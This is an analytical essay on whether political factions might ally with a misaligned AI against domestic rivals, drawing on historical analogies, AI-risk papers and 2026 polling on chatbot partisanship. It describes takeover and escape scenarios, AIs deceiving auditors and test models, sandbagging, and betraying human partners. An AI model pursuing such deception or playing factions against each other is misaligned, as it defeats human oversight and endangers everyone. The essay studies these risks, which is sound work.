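In 1977 the Soviet Union briefly armed both Somalia and Ethiopia, but both objected and it had to choose between them. An AI might never have to choose, because copies of one model can advise both sides in separate conversations. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an AI that advises everyone with ambitions. It gives better advice to one man and his allies, and subtly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. That AI serves the man, but an AI with its own goals could favour whichever side was more useful to it at the time.

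A faction has less bargaining power with a misaligned AI if the AI could deal with the faction's rivals instead. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several interchangeable groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without an agreement, because the others can undercut it. If either of two parties could block a law on shutting down AI systems, the AI would need only one of them and could deal with the one that asked for less. A group does better if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips.

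An AI might still become one party's patron if the other party avoided it. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) described early adopters of AI in politics opening a gap between the parties, and predicted that one side would be the main user of AI in the 2026 campaign.

Another difference is that the AI would already be inside the institutions it was trying to influence. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model working in a government agency can pose the same danger as a disloyal employee, and that agencies have not adapted their programmes for catching disloyal employees to cover such models. When the Derg wanted the Americans out of Ethiopia, it expelled their advisers and closed their communications station. A ministry whose payments and records ran on an AI system might not be able to remove it without stopping its own work.

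In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein compares humans and AIs to two ethnic groups in the same country. He thinks a conflict between them might be a civil war, perhaps beginning in a state with weak institutions. In this comparison, the AI is an outsider only in the sense that it does not belong to the political community.

The most important difference is that an AI might not need its partner after they had won. Spain still needed the Tlaxcalans after 1521, which is one reason they eventually got their exemption from tribute. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people will give them a share only because their cooperation raises its output. The largest share it will give them is therefore the fraction of its output that it would lose without them.

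Suppose technology has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce 70% of its output without people, it might give them up to 30%, and they could be better off than before. If it could produce 80% without them, it would give them at most 20%, which is too little. Greater capability changes these limits only if it also makes the AI more independent. In the 80% case, if people could still do damage worth 10% of the AI's output, the most it would give them would rise to 30%.

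*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is a little more hopeful. It argues that a misaligned and enormously strong AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and considers an AI that is too strong for people to punish but has to compete with other AIs for what people produce. Such competition might restrain it, but only while human output is worth competing for. In Mohseni's model, competition among AIs cannot raise people's share beyond the limit above, which falls to zero as the AIs learn to manage without people.

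### Three routes to the AI's side

A faction could help a misaligned AI in three ways. It might know that the AI was misaligned and side with it anyway. It might mistakenly think the AI was its own tool. Or it might have no dealings with the AI but block action against the AI because its rivals were demanding that action.

The fullest story of people knowingly siding with an AI is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In this scenario, two AI systems announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of people, but less than half, accept them as their new government. A global war follows, and the AIs' side wins. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, but the AIs secretly build an economy that can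 run without people and then use them as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman write that the AIs' supporters hope to ally with a rising power, which is bandwagoning. Nobody in the scenario joins the AIs to defeat a domestic enemy they already feared, although such people would be easy to add. The proportion who join is Critch and Tsimerman's own guess.

An online debate about deals with AIs included a case closer to David's theory. One participant imagined living under aliens who were oppressing humans and building AI, and would probably side with the AI. This participant thought the AI had a decent chance of giving something in return, while the aliens would fail to reward anyone even if some of them meant well. Siding with the AI would be omnibalancing if the oppressor were a hated government instead of aliens. Another participant replied that an AI planning to betray its partners would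 make the same promises as an honest one, and that telling them apart would be hardest early on, when it mattered most.

Forethought thinks that people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned. But they might well use one that hid its goals, and the coup might succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

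The scenario from the AI Futures Project shows how someone who most fears his rivals at home could come to rely on an AI whose goals he cannot inspect. The head of the leading AI company expects the government to nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. To keep control, he has an AI secretly train its successors to be loyal to him. Rival executives suspect him and demand an audit, but his AI deceives the weaker AIs that test it. Officials dismiss the rivals' doubts as envy, which is partly right.

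In the story the AI really is loyal to him, but AI Futures Project points out that events would look basically the same from outside if the AI were exploiting him and meant to turn on him later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he sees a 20% chance that it is secretly misaligned. He orders a test that catches 30% of misaligned systems and never accuses a loyal one. If the AI passes, he should still put the chance at about 15%. If the AI can recognise tests, passing would be even less informative. Mohseni adds that even an aligned AI may hide its abilities if it is very capable and expects people to stop any system that seems too capable, so catching it hiding them would not prove that it is misaligned.

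Readers of Forethought's report have disagreed about whether an attempted coup would help misaligned AIs take power. One thought it would make a takeover very easy for them, because most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not easily use people to watch the AIs and would have to trust them. If the AIs nevertheless handed power to the leader, this reader thought, that would be a sign that they were loyal and that an AI takeover had never been likely. Another replied that a misaligned AI might find a human figurehead convenient, for example in dealing with other governments, and keep using people until it had enough power. That seems right, so a leader who is still in office a year after such a coup has weaker evidence of the AIs' loyalty than he may think.

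A party can block action against an AI without plotting with it. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies grow strong enough to defend themselves against governments. The left backs one side and the right backs the other. Fairly authoritarian countries in effect nationalise the industry, but elsewhere legislatures cannot agree on laws to regulate the companies. The robots obey their companies, so the scenario does not involve misaligned AI. But a legislature could deadlock in the same way over a misaligned AI, and the party blocking action would not have to trust the AI or get anything from it.

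One reader of Forethought's report described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the danger of AI-enabled coups by putting their own allies in charge of the AI companies. An opposition party would have good reason to resist that kind of oversight, even if the AI was dangerous and the oversight would have detected the danger.

Mohseni's model illustrates how much obstruction could matter. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 20% of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. If inspectors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 60% of what they hold, the average penalty is 30%, and the misaligned systems die out. If a party cuts the inspectors' budget and they catch only 30%, the penalty falls to 18%, and the misaligned systems spread. Real inspections are unlikely to have such a clear threshold, but the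 party in this example would have changed the outcome without supporting the AI.

The table below shows what each route requires of the faction.

| | Knowingly sides with the AI | Thinks the AI is its tool | Blocks action against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears its rival more than the AI | Yes | Does not fear the AI | Only has to oppose the rival's plan |
| Expects the AI's help to be decisive | Yes | Yes | No |
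| Believes the AI's promises | Yes, or accepts the risk | Sees no need for a promise | No |
| Has to arrange cooperation | Yes | Already gives it instructions | No |

Any particular faction is least likely to side with the AI knowingly, because that requires the most from the faction. Blocking action against the AI requires very little and resembles what parties already do.

### Would the support outlast the rival?

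Suppose four officials each give an AI unauthorized access to a government network. One hopes the AI will find evidence against a minister she hates. Another has grown fond of it. A third took a bribe, like the employee in Critch and Tsimerman's story who copies secret code after a robot brings a bag of cash. The fourth thinks AI would make better decisions than people, a view with serious defenders. An essay published by Forethought, for example, argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly.

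The AI gets the same access from all of them, so their actions do not reveal their motives. The test is whether their support would end if the rival disappeared. If the minister resigned, the official who hated her would have no further reason to help it. The others would keep helping, although the one who took the bribe might stop when the payments ended.

The test works best when applied to the moment of choosing. After a few years, the official who hated the minister may depend on the AI for her work or fear that it will expose her. She would then keep helping it after the minister had gone, even though she started out of rivalry. An AI that depended on her hatred would have a reason to keep the minister looking dangerous.

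One way to tell why a party blocks action against an AI is to see what it does when its rival changes position. A party that opposes inspections while its rival demands them, then supports the same inspections once the rival opposes them, was probably never defending the AI. A party that keeps its position whoever is in government, as many Republicans did on aid to Ukraine, probably cares about the policy itself.

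### Whether the rival is worse than the AI

A faction would knowingly side with an AI only if it feared its rival more than the AI. Most arguments about AI risk assume that fearing the rival more would be a mistake. Tom Davidson doubts this in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), also published by Forethought. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group.

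Davidson begins by comparing typical humans with typical AIs. People often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous during human evolution. Current AI models are more patient and honest than most people, and developers can reward good behaviour in training much more consistently than evolution or society did.

The relevant comparison, though, is between an AI that has seized power and a person who has. Each is likely to be worse than the average AI or person. Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would mean developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but this would not show that they had also failed to give it decent values. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless and self-absorbed, and people are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects that an AI able to take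 over would be too competent to make certain disastrous mistakes, while admitting that a human ruler could ask an AI for advice.

Davidson gives some of the best objections to this argument. Nobody knows much about the values of future AIs, so they could be much stranger than those of any human. Developers may also train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and using resources well. AIs trained this way might not be cruel, but they could spend the future on projects that are worthless to people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that earlier debates had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. The commenter also noted that many readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse".

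Some people have reached the opposite conclusion to Davidson's about what to fear. A reader of Forethought's report supposed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If a human takeover also ruled out an AI one, anyone who put the risk of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human one. But a human takeover might not rule out an AI takeover, since a coup that relied on AI could make one easier.

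Davidson's essay does not settle the comparison, but it is close enough that a reasonable person could fear a particular human more than a misaligned AI. A faction's rival might also govern most people tolerably but imprison the faction's members, so the faction could prefer the AI even if Davidson is wrong about humanity as a whole. In an ordinary democracy, though, the rival is likely only to win an election and then face another one. A faction that expects this should accept very little risk from the AI under the inequality for when to join an outsider, especially if a betrayal could mean death.

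Davidson's argument is also a way to check someone's motive. It applies to any person who seizes power, including the leader of one's own party, so anyone who accepts it on its merits should worry just as much about a coup by a friend. A person who applies it only to opponents is probably siding with the AI out of rivalry and using the argument as a respectable justification.

### Strong enough to help, weak enough to need help

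An AI's help has to be decisive to be worth the danger, and it might be. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The conquistadors Kokotajlo describes also tipped the balance in wars between much larger armies. But if the rival has an AI of similar quality, the advantage mostly disappears. One participant in the debates about AI and war expects "rogue AIs+humans" to face AIs with other humans, and thinks that even the AIs on the second side might be unsure which side they preferred.

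A deal between a faction and a misaligned AI has little to offer one side or the other unless the AI is strong enough to decide the contest but unable to win alone. *A taxonomy of barriers* describes a similar window for developers. If AI progresses very fast, there may be little time between when a company can control an AI without a deal and when the AI is too powerful for the company to win over with one.

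The window may be wider for factions. An AI could be very good at hacking and persuasion while still depending on people to run power stations, make chips and carry out orders. It would have a lot to offer and a strong reason to cooperate for now. The AIs in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario are at roughly this stage when the war begins, and they kill their human partners only after robots can run the economy. The faction's position would get worse as the robots improved, perhaps without the faction noticing.

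### Believing the AI's promise

The commitment problem is therefore harder here than it was for Maxixcatl, who could at least see how many Spaniards there were. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities will keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, so both sides can expect any bargain to become outdated soon. Humans and AIs would also lack the similarities that help enemies limit a war. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory.

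Goldstein treats humanity and AI as two sides, and he limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. But a faction that allied with such an AI would face the same difficulty once their common enemy was gone.

Several researchers want to make bargains between humans and AIs more credible for the opposite purpose, in the hope that developers could reward misaligned AIs for helping to prevent a takeover. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI might be willing to help its developers against stronger, later AIs, which might not share its goals either. Because it could not be sure that the developers would keep their promises, they would have to offer it better terms.

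Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people compensate them later after checking that they kept their word. AIs cannot sign contracts because the law does not treat them as persons, so another suggestion is to set up a foundation whose trustees would represent them.

A company also has to convince an AI that an offer is real, since developers regularly deceive AIs in tests. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes an "honesty string", a phrase that a company promises to use only when it is telling the truth. The company would publish the phrase so that its AIs learned about it in training, and would stop outsiders from using it in their own messages. It would also compensate AIs for harm they suffered by helping. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy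 for credible communication with AI systems* has a similar aim. None of this is established practice, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal would involve and whether to consider one at all.

These schemes mostly help an AI trust human promises, but a faction needs to be able to trust the AI's promises. *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that people underrate this second problem, and separates promises that people can check immediately from those they can only check later. An AI can prove some things immediately, for example by handing over evidence that its copies sabotaged research. Even that may be difficult, since a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* warns that an AI may be unable to give convincing evidence that it is misaligned. A faction would care most about a promise not to take over, which is much harder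 to check.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes commitments that AI agents cannot break, backed by formal proofs that a given failure cannot happen. These would remove the main objection to siding with an AI if they worked for something as broad as "do not betray us", but they seem better suited to narrow limits on what an agent may do. The paper also notes that credible commitments can support harmful cooperation and make threats more believable, and suggests requiring additional approval or disclosure for some contracts. Mohseni adds that people should make any binding commitments early, because an AI that no longer needed people would have most of the bargaining power over the terms.

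### Arranging the cooperation

Even if a faction fears its rival more than the AI, needs the AI's help and believes its promise, it would still have to make an agreement with the AI and keep it secret. An AI may behave as if it had different goals in different conversations, so an agreement with one copy might not bind the others. *A taxonomy of barriers* describes this problem as manageable for simple deals, but a plan to change the government is more complicated.

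The developers could also obstruct such a deal. They might offer the AI something better, although they could not always offer more than a government could. They could train it to refuse deals with outsiders, or fill its training data with false passwords so that no faction could prove who it was. One commenter on the taxonomy expected governments that took AI risk seriously to take an "extremely grim view" of private negotiations with systems known to be misaligned. A faction would have to risk prosecution for treason to get a promise it could not enforce.

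All this makes any particular faction unlikely to agree, but the AI would need only one. If each of the four requirements had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, about 6% of factions would meet all four. If the AI could approach twenty factions, the chance that at least one was suitable would be almost three in four. Real factions are not independent of one another, and one that refused might report the AI to the police. Still, a system in conversation with millions of people would be well placed to look for a suitable one.

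Someone in an online debate countered that humanity as a whole outlasted the Neanderthals, even though people probably had many chances to gain an advantage over human rivals by helping individual Neanderthals. This is very weak evidence, since nobody knows how often people did so or what the Neanderthals could have offered them.

Governments would be the most useful partners. A few private supporters could give an AI money, but they could hardly give it weapons or legal rights that others would find hard to take back. This is one reason some people worry about an AI that escapes from its developer and allies with a hostile state. The usual example is an AI that escapes from OpenAI and goes to North Korea. A sceptic objected that an AI which served North Korea would be aligned with North Korea, so the problem would be an ordinary conflict between countries. That would be true if the AI obeyed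 North Korea. But if it had escaped to pursue its own goals, North Korea would also have a misaligned AI in its data centres.

A government might accept such an AI for protection against foreign enemies, as Walt would expect. Its rulers might also fear their own officers and want the AI to watch them. They would then have the reason David gives for taking the risk, but they would be giving the AI control over the same weapons that made them fear the officers.

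## What people now say about AI and their opponents

Rulers seldom tell pollsters whether they would let an AI watch their officers, but American pollsters asked the public many questions about AI in the autumn of 2026, before the midterm elections of 3 November. None of the questions below offered a choice between a misaligned AI and a hated opponent. They covered parts of that choice, such as whether people would accept rule by an AI, or whether a chatbot seems to favour a party.

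### How far AI divides the parties

Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI much less than about most things. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The proportion was about the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. On other issues, the gap between the parties ranged from 65 to 76 percentage points.

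An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast" and only 8% "too slow", and that the worries crossed party lines. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half thought the same about competing with China.

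President Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His argument is the closest mainstream politics has come to accepting a dangerous AI to beat a rival, and the poll suggests that most people care more about control. But the rival is a foreign state, so the argument fits Walt's theory better than David's, and its supporters expect the AI to be an American tool.

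A *Politico* poll in September came closer to a real choice. According to Joe Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, it asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Some 62%, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, said they would stop and hope that other laboratories did the same, while 38% said they would carry on. Those who chose to stop accepted that a competitor might not, so the question involved a rival, but only a commercial one.

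Wilkins goes too far in inferring that a presidential candidate who favoured AI would lose badly to one who opposed it. The respondents were imagining that they had already seen the signs of disaster, but real voters would first have to agree that there were any.

The parties differ more over how serious the danger is. In an *Economist* and YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Republicans had a president of their own party arguing against slowing down. Myrick similarly found that the same warning about China could divide or unite the parties, depending on who gave it.

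The division could grow. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI, for a paper circulated as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They used a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers, not by age, income or party. It produced four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The most hopeful group expected AI to help workers and lower prices. Those who felt threatened expected companies to use it to replace people and save money, and they preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters "along existing partisan lines".

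A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) seems to contradict this. Its researchers questioned 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The Wisconsin researchers asked largely about risks and benefits in general, while Borwein and colleagues asked about jobs, prices and product quality. People can be equally uneasy about AI and still disagree about whom it will hurt. In any case, a dispute between the parties over AI and jobs would be very different from one party treating AI as an ally against the other.

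The most relevant result on party politics may be from Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), which found that Americans wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but this finding is unfavorable to both parties. Someone who wants inspections of AI companies may still oppose the other party's version of them, so a party could block action against an AI even if most of its voters were worried about AI.

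### Whether a threat from machines unites people

So much agreement might mean that AI gives people a common opponent and makes their old quarrels seem smaller. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), by the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, reports evidence for this from six studies with a total of 3,312 participants.

In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers tended to be less anxious about human groups other than their own. This was only a correlation, so the researchers next ran experiments, prompting some participants to think about robots taking over human work. These participants showed less prejudice than the others and were readier to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives by marriage. In a simulated workplace, they also paid members of different groups more equally. The last two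 studies were designed to find the reason. In them, thinking about robots made people feel more strongly that all humans belong to one group, a feeling Jackson, Castelo and Gray call panhumanism.

If the same thing happened with a misaligned AI, siding with it would become less attractive. In the model of when a faction should join an outsider, panhumanism would raise *B*, the value the faction puts on living under its rival, and so reduce the risk it should accept from the outsider.

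But Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found nearly the reverse in the same year. Their *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* covers twelve studies with 31,581 participants, including American and European survey data going back to 1986. People who worried more about automation were more hostile to immigrants and more supportive of restricting immigration. In an experiment about layoffs, automation also led participants to discriminate more against immigrant workers.

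The difference probably comes from what people were thinking about. A robot can remind them of what all humans have in common, but if it threatens to take half the jobs in a factory, it also gives them a reason to fight over the remaining jobs. Jackson, Castelo and Gray accept that automation may make tensions worse in some circumstances. Their result is therefore more likely to apply to an AI that threatens everyone equally than to one that offers to help one faction, which would create winners and losers among people, as automation does. They also studied mainly racial and religious differences, and a political party, unlike most religious groups, has a rival that may soon control the government.

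### An AI or a politician

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked just over 2,000 people about futures in which AI goes well. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. About 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing. The second part of *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius 2026) adds that about two thirds rejected a comfortable life like that of well-kept pet dogs, and six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm.

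The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran another poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September, which defined superintelligent AI as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built.

Most people turn down a benevolent AI ruler, and even fewer would probably accept a misaligned one. But these questions leave out the human alternative. Someone asked about living under an AI may compare it with the present, or with a government they would like. A partisan who fears the other party would compare it with rule by that party. Not all of the people who did not reject AI rule favour it, either. When Blue Rose asked about a world without work, 65% were against it, 20% welcomed it and 15% were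 unsure.

A 2021 poll by IE University in Madrid did compare AI with politicians, asking 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, with support reaching 66% in Spain, while 60% of Americans and 69% of people in Britain were against. Opinions may have changed since, because respondents then had little experience of capable AI. A few seats in a parliament are also much less than control of a country. Still, the idea attracted far more support than the AI-run world in the Blue Rose poll, and many of the Europeans probably had their own politicians in mind.

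Experiments suggest that people are more willing to let AI make decisions when they are reminded of human bias. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), Marius Claudy, Karl Aquino and Maja Graso found that people considered AI more capable of impartiality than humans, but still preferred a human to decide how to share out scarce resources. They preferred the AI when the researchers drew attention to human bias. In four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2021) found that emphasising racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made participants more willing to let an algorithm decide which Covid patients to treat first.

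These participants turned to a machine because they distrusted people, which is roughly the motive for siding with an outsider out of rivalry. But they saw the machine as a neutral umpire with a narrow job, and nobody suggested that it might have its own aims or refuse to give the job back. The experiments show that fear of unfair treatment can overcome a dislike of algorithms, but not whether it could overcome a fear of being ruled by one.

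A direct test would ask people whether an AI or a human official should control something important, such as the police. Researchers would randomly vary whether the official came from the respondent's own party or the opposing one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 12% chose the AI over an official from their own party and 30% chose it over an opponent. The 12% might admire AI or dislike all politicians. The 18-point difference would be the share siding with the AI out of rivalry, since they want it only when the alternative is an opponent.

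The researchers would then have to repeat the test with an AI that pursues goals nobody chose for it. If the 18 points fell to 2, rivalry would make people accept an impartial machine but not a misaligned one. The researchers would still have to discount the answers somewhat, because choosing the AI in a survey is an easy way to insult the other party.

### The argument about handing over power

Some people want to hand power to AI, but the reasons they give are not about defeating rivals at home. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander raised the idea that people might hand all governance to an AI once it was good enough at governing. Later that month Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI both said humans should stay in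 charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will.

*Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a written interview with Anthropic's model Claude, presents a case for handing power to an AI. Politicians are biased and self-interested, so an AI that had neither fault and could handle harder trade-offs might govern better. The interview concludes that such a ruler must know the relevant facts, be able to carry out its decisions, and meet two requirements that are harder to check: treating people impartially and being on humanity's side.

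This complaint applies to politicians of every party and doesn't single out a domestic opponent. The discussion also assumes that people have solved the problem of getting an AI's goals right. Someone persuaded by the argument would be siding with AI out of loyalty and should lose interest if the AI turned out to be misaligned, while someone who sided with an AI out of rivalry might still support it.

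The two motives could still mix. A person who says politicians are too biased to govern may be thinking mostly of the other party's politicians, and might say something different after their own party won an election.

### Chatbots that pick a party

Political rivals have more to fight over when an AI already seems to favor one side. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, and both could search the web. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt asked for one candidate and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding".

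Headlines reported that GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92% of the time. In *AI也有政黨傾向*, the Taiwanese reporter Lin (林, 2026) found from Convovo's public data that these percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. Convovo asked each model about each race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
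| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate, or unclear | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

GPT named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66%. Local politics had a limited effect on these large leans. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI objected that the study used an interface for software developers and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, so it did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo's researchers had already noted that both companies' consumer apps refused to answer. The objection is fair against claims about ordinary users, but it is weaker as a defence of the model. Parikh later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, and they largely matched the earlier results. He also thinks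 the lean could show up in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

Chatbots have probably changed few votes. A Pew Research Center survey found that only 8% of Americans use them for election information. If one in twenty of those people changed their vote because of a chatbot's answer, that would be 0.4% of the electorate, which would matter only in a very close race.

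Parikh also ran tests with web search turned off. In a sample of 30 races, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 when given the candidates' names, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. In a fuller test that listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in only 43, according to Lin. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean comes from its training and Grok's from what it looks up. Grok's search results often included a Christian conservative voter guide and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see, which may be another cause of its lean.

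Grok's lean has also changed, or at least depends on the question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a July 2025 change to Grok's standing instructions told it to assume that some information from the media was biased, and that users accused it of tilting to the right. That November, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok was recommending Democrats on sample ballots. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

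That rating comes from the largest study of how people see the politics of AI. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant. The study measured how the answers looked to readers, and an answer can look slanted to both sides and still be accurate.

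A Japanese study shows how a political lean in AI models can arise without anyone choosing it. During the general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes Grok, 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. A profile's policy views shifted the recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while details such as gender and region shifted it by at most 7. All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held similar positions. When profiles included no policy views, three of the five models mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

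The models had been drawing on the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, which is free online, and treating it as ordinary news. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) explains that Japan's main newspapers block AI companies' software from reading their sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that American campaign strategists were publishing more material online in formats that chatbots can use more easily, such as bullet points.

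### An ally without a plan

None of these systems appears to be a misaligned AI seeking power. A political lean that the developers did not want is a product fault and, in a loose sense, a failure to give the system the goals they intended. But the voting studies show only a tendency to answer one kind of question in one way. A system working for a Republican victory would be unlikely to stop naming Republicans when it lost its search engine, especially if the prompt listed the candidates and their parties. GPT's lean is steadier, but nothing in the study suggests that the model did anything to bring about a Democratic victory beyond answering the question. If an owner adjusts a chatbot to favour a party, the chatbot is doing what its owner wants, and any plan is the owner's.

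Voters may not care about this distinction. A chatbot that recommends one party's candidates to millions of people could look like an ally to that party and an enemy to the other, even if it favored those candidates only because of which newspapers were free to read.

Politicians have begun to talk about AI in these terms. On 1 December 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, Vice-President JD Vance gave a speech in Alabama about the party's future. He said that, with the "possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were "extremely progressive in their politics" and would build their worldview into every answer. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) also quotes him claiming that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race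 or gender. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Musk was the only person who had been caught doing what Vance described.

Vance was accusing the developers more than the machines. He asked who the machines answer to, which is a reasonable question whichever party asks it. But a listener could easily conclude that AI belongs to the other side and oppose it for that reason. By Hassig's account, Xicotencatl similarly opposed the Spaniards because his rival supported them. People who oppose AI on these grounds might stop if a powerful AI favoured Republicans.

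Companies also have a reason to offer each side its own model. Fox News reported that Musk and X were promoting a new version of Grok as the least "politically correct" chatbot, and that users were comparing its "non woke" answers with those of its competitors. Brookings has noted that chatbots on conservative social media sites are dividing the market, although their quality is uneven.

Some evidence goes against this picture. Hall writes that neither party's supporters seemed to want an AI that kept them in "their cozy echo chambers". Many people just want help with a long ballot. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* interviewed Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude which best matched his values. A carefully neutral tool may also make people less hostile. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment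 with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which those who used an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data reported less animosity towards the other party than a comparison group did.

That guide was a research project, and its designers had no stake in who won. Commercial chatbots have owners with political interests and face accusations of bias from politicians, so they may have a harder time keeping both parties' trust. If a later model from one of these companies turned out to be misaligned, the party it seemed to work against would probably complain first, and the other party might dismiss the warning because it had heard the same complaint many times before.
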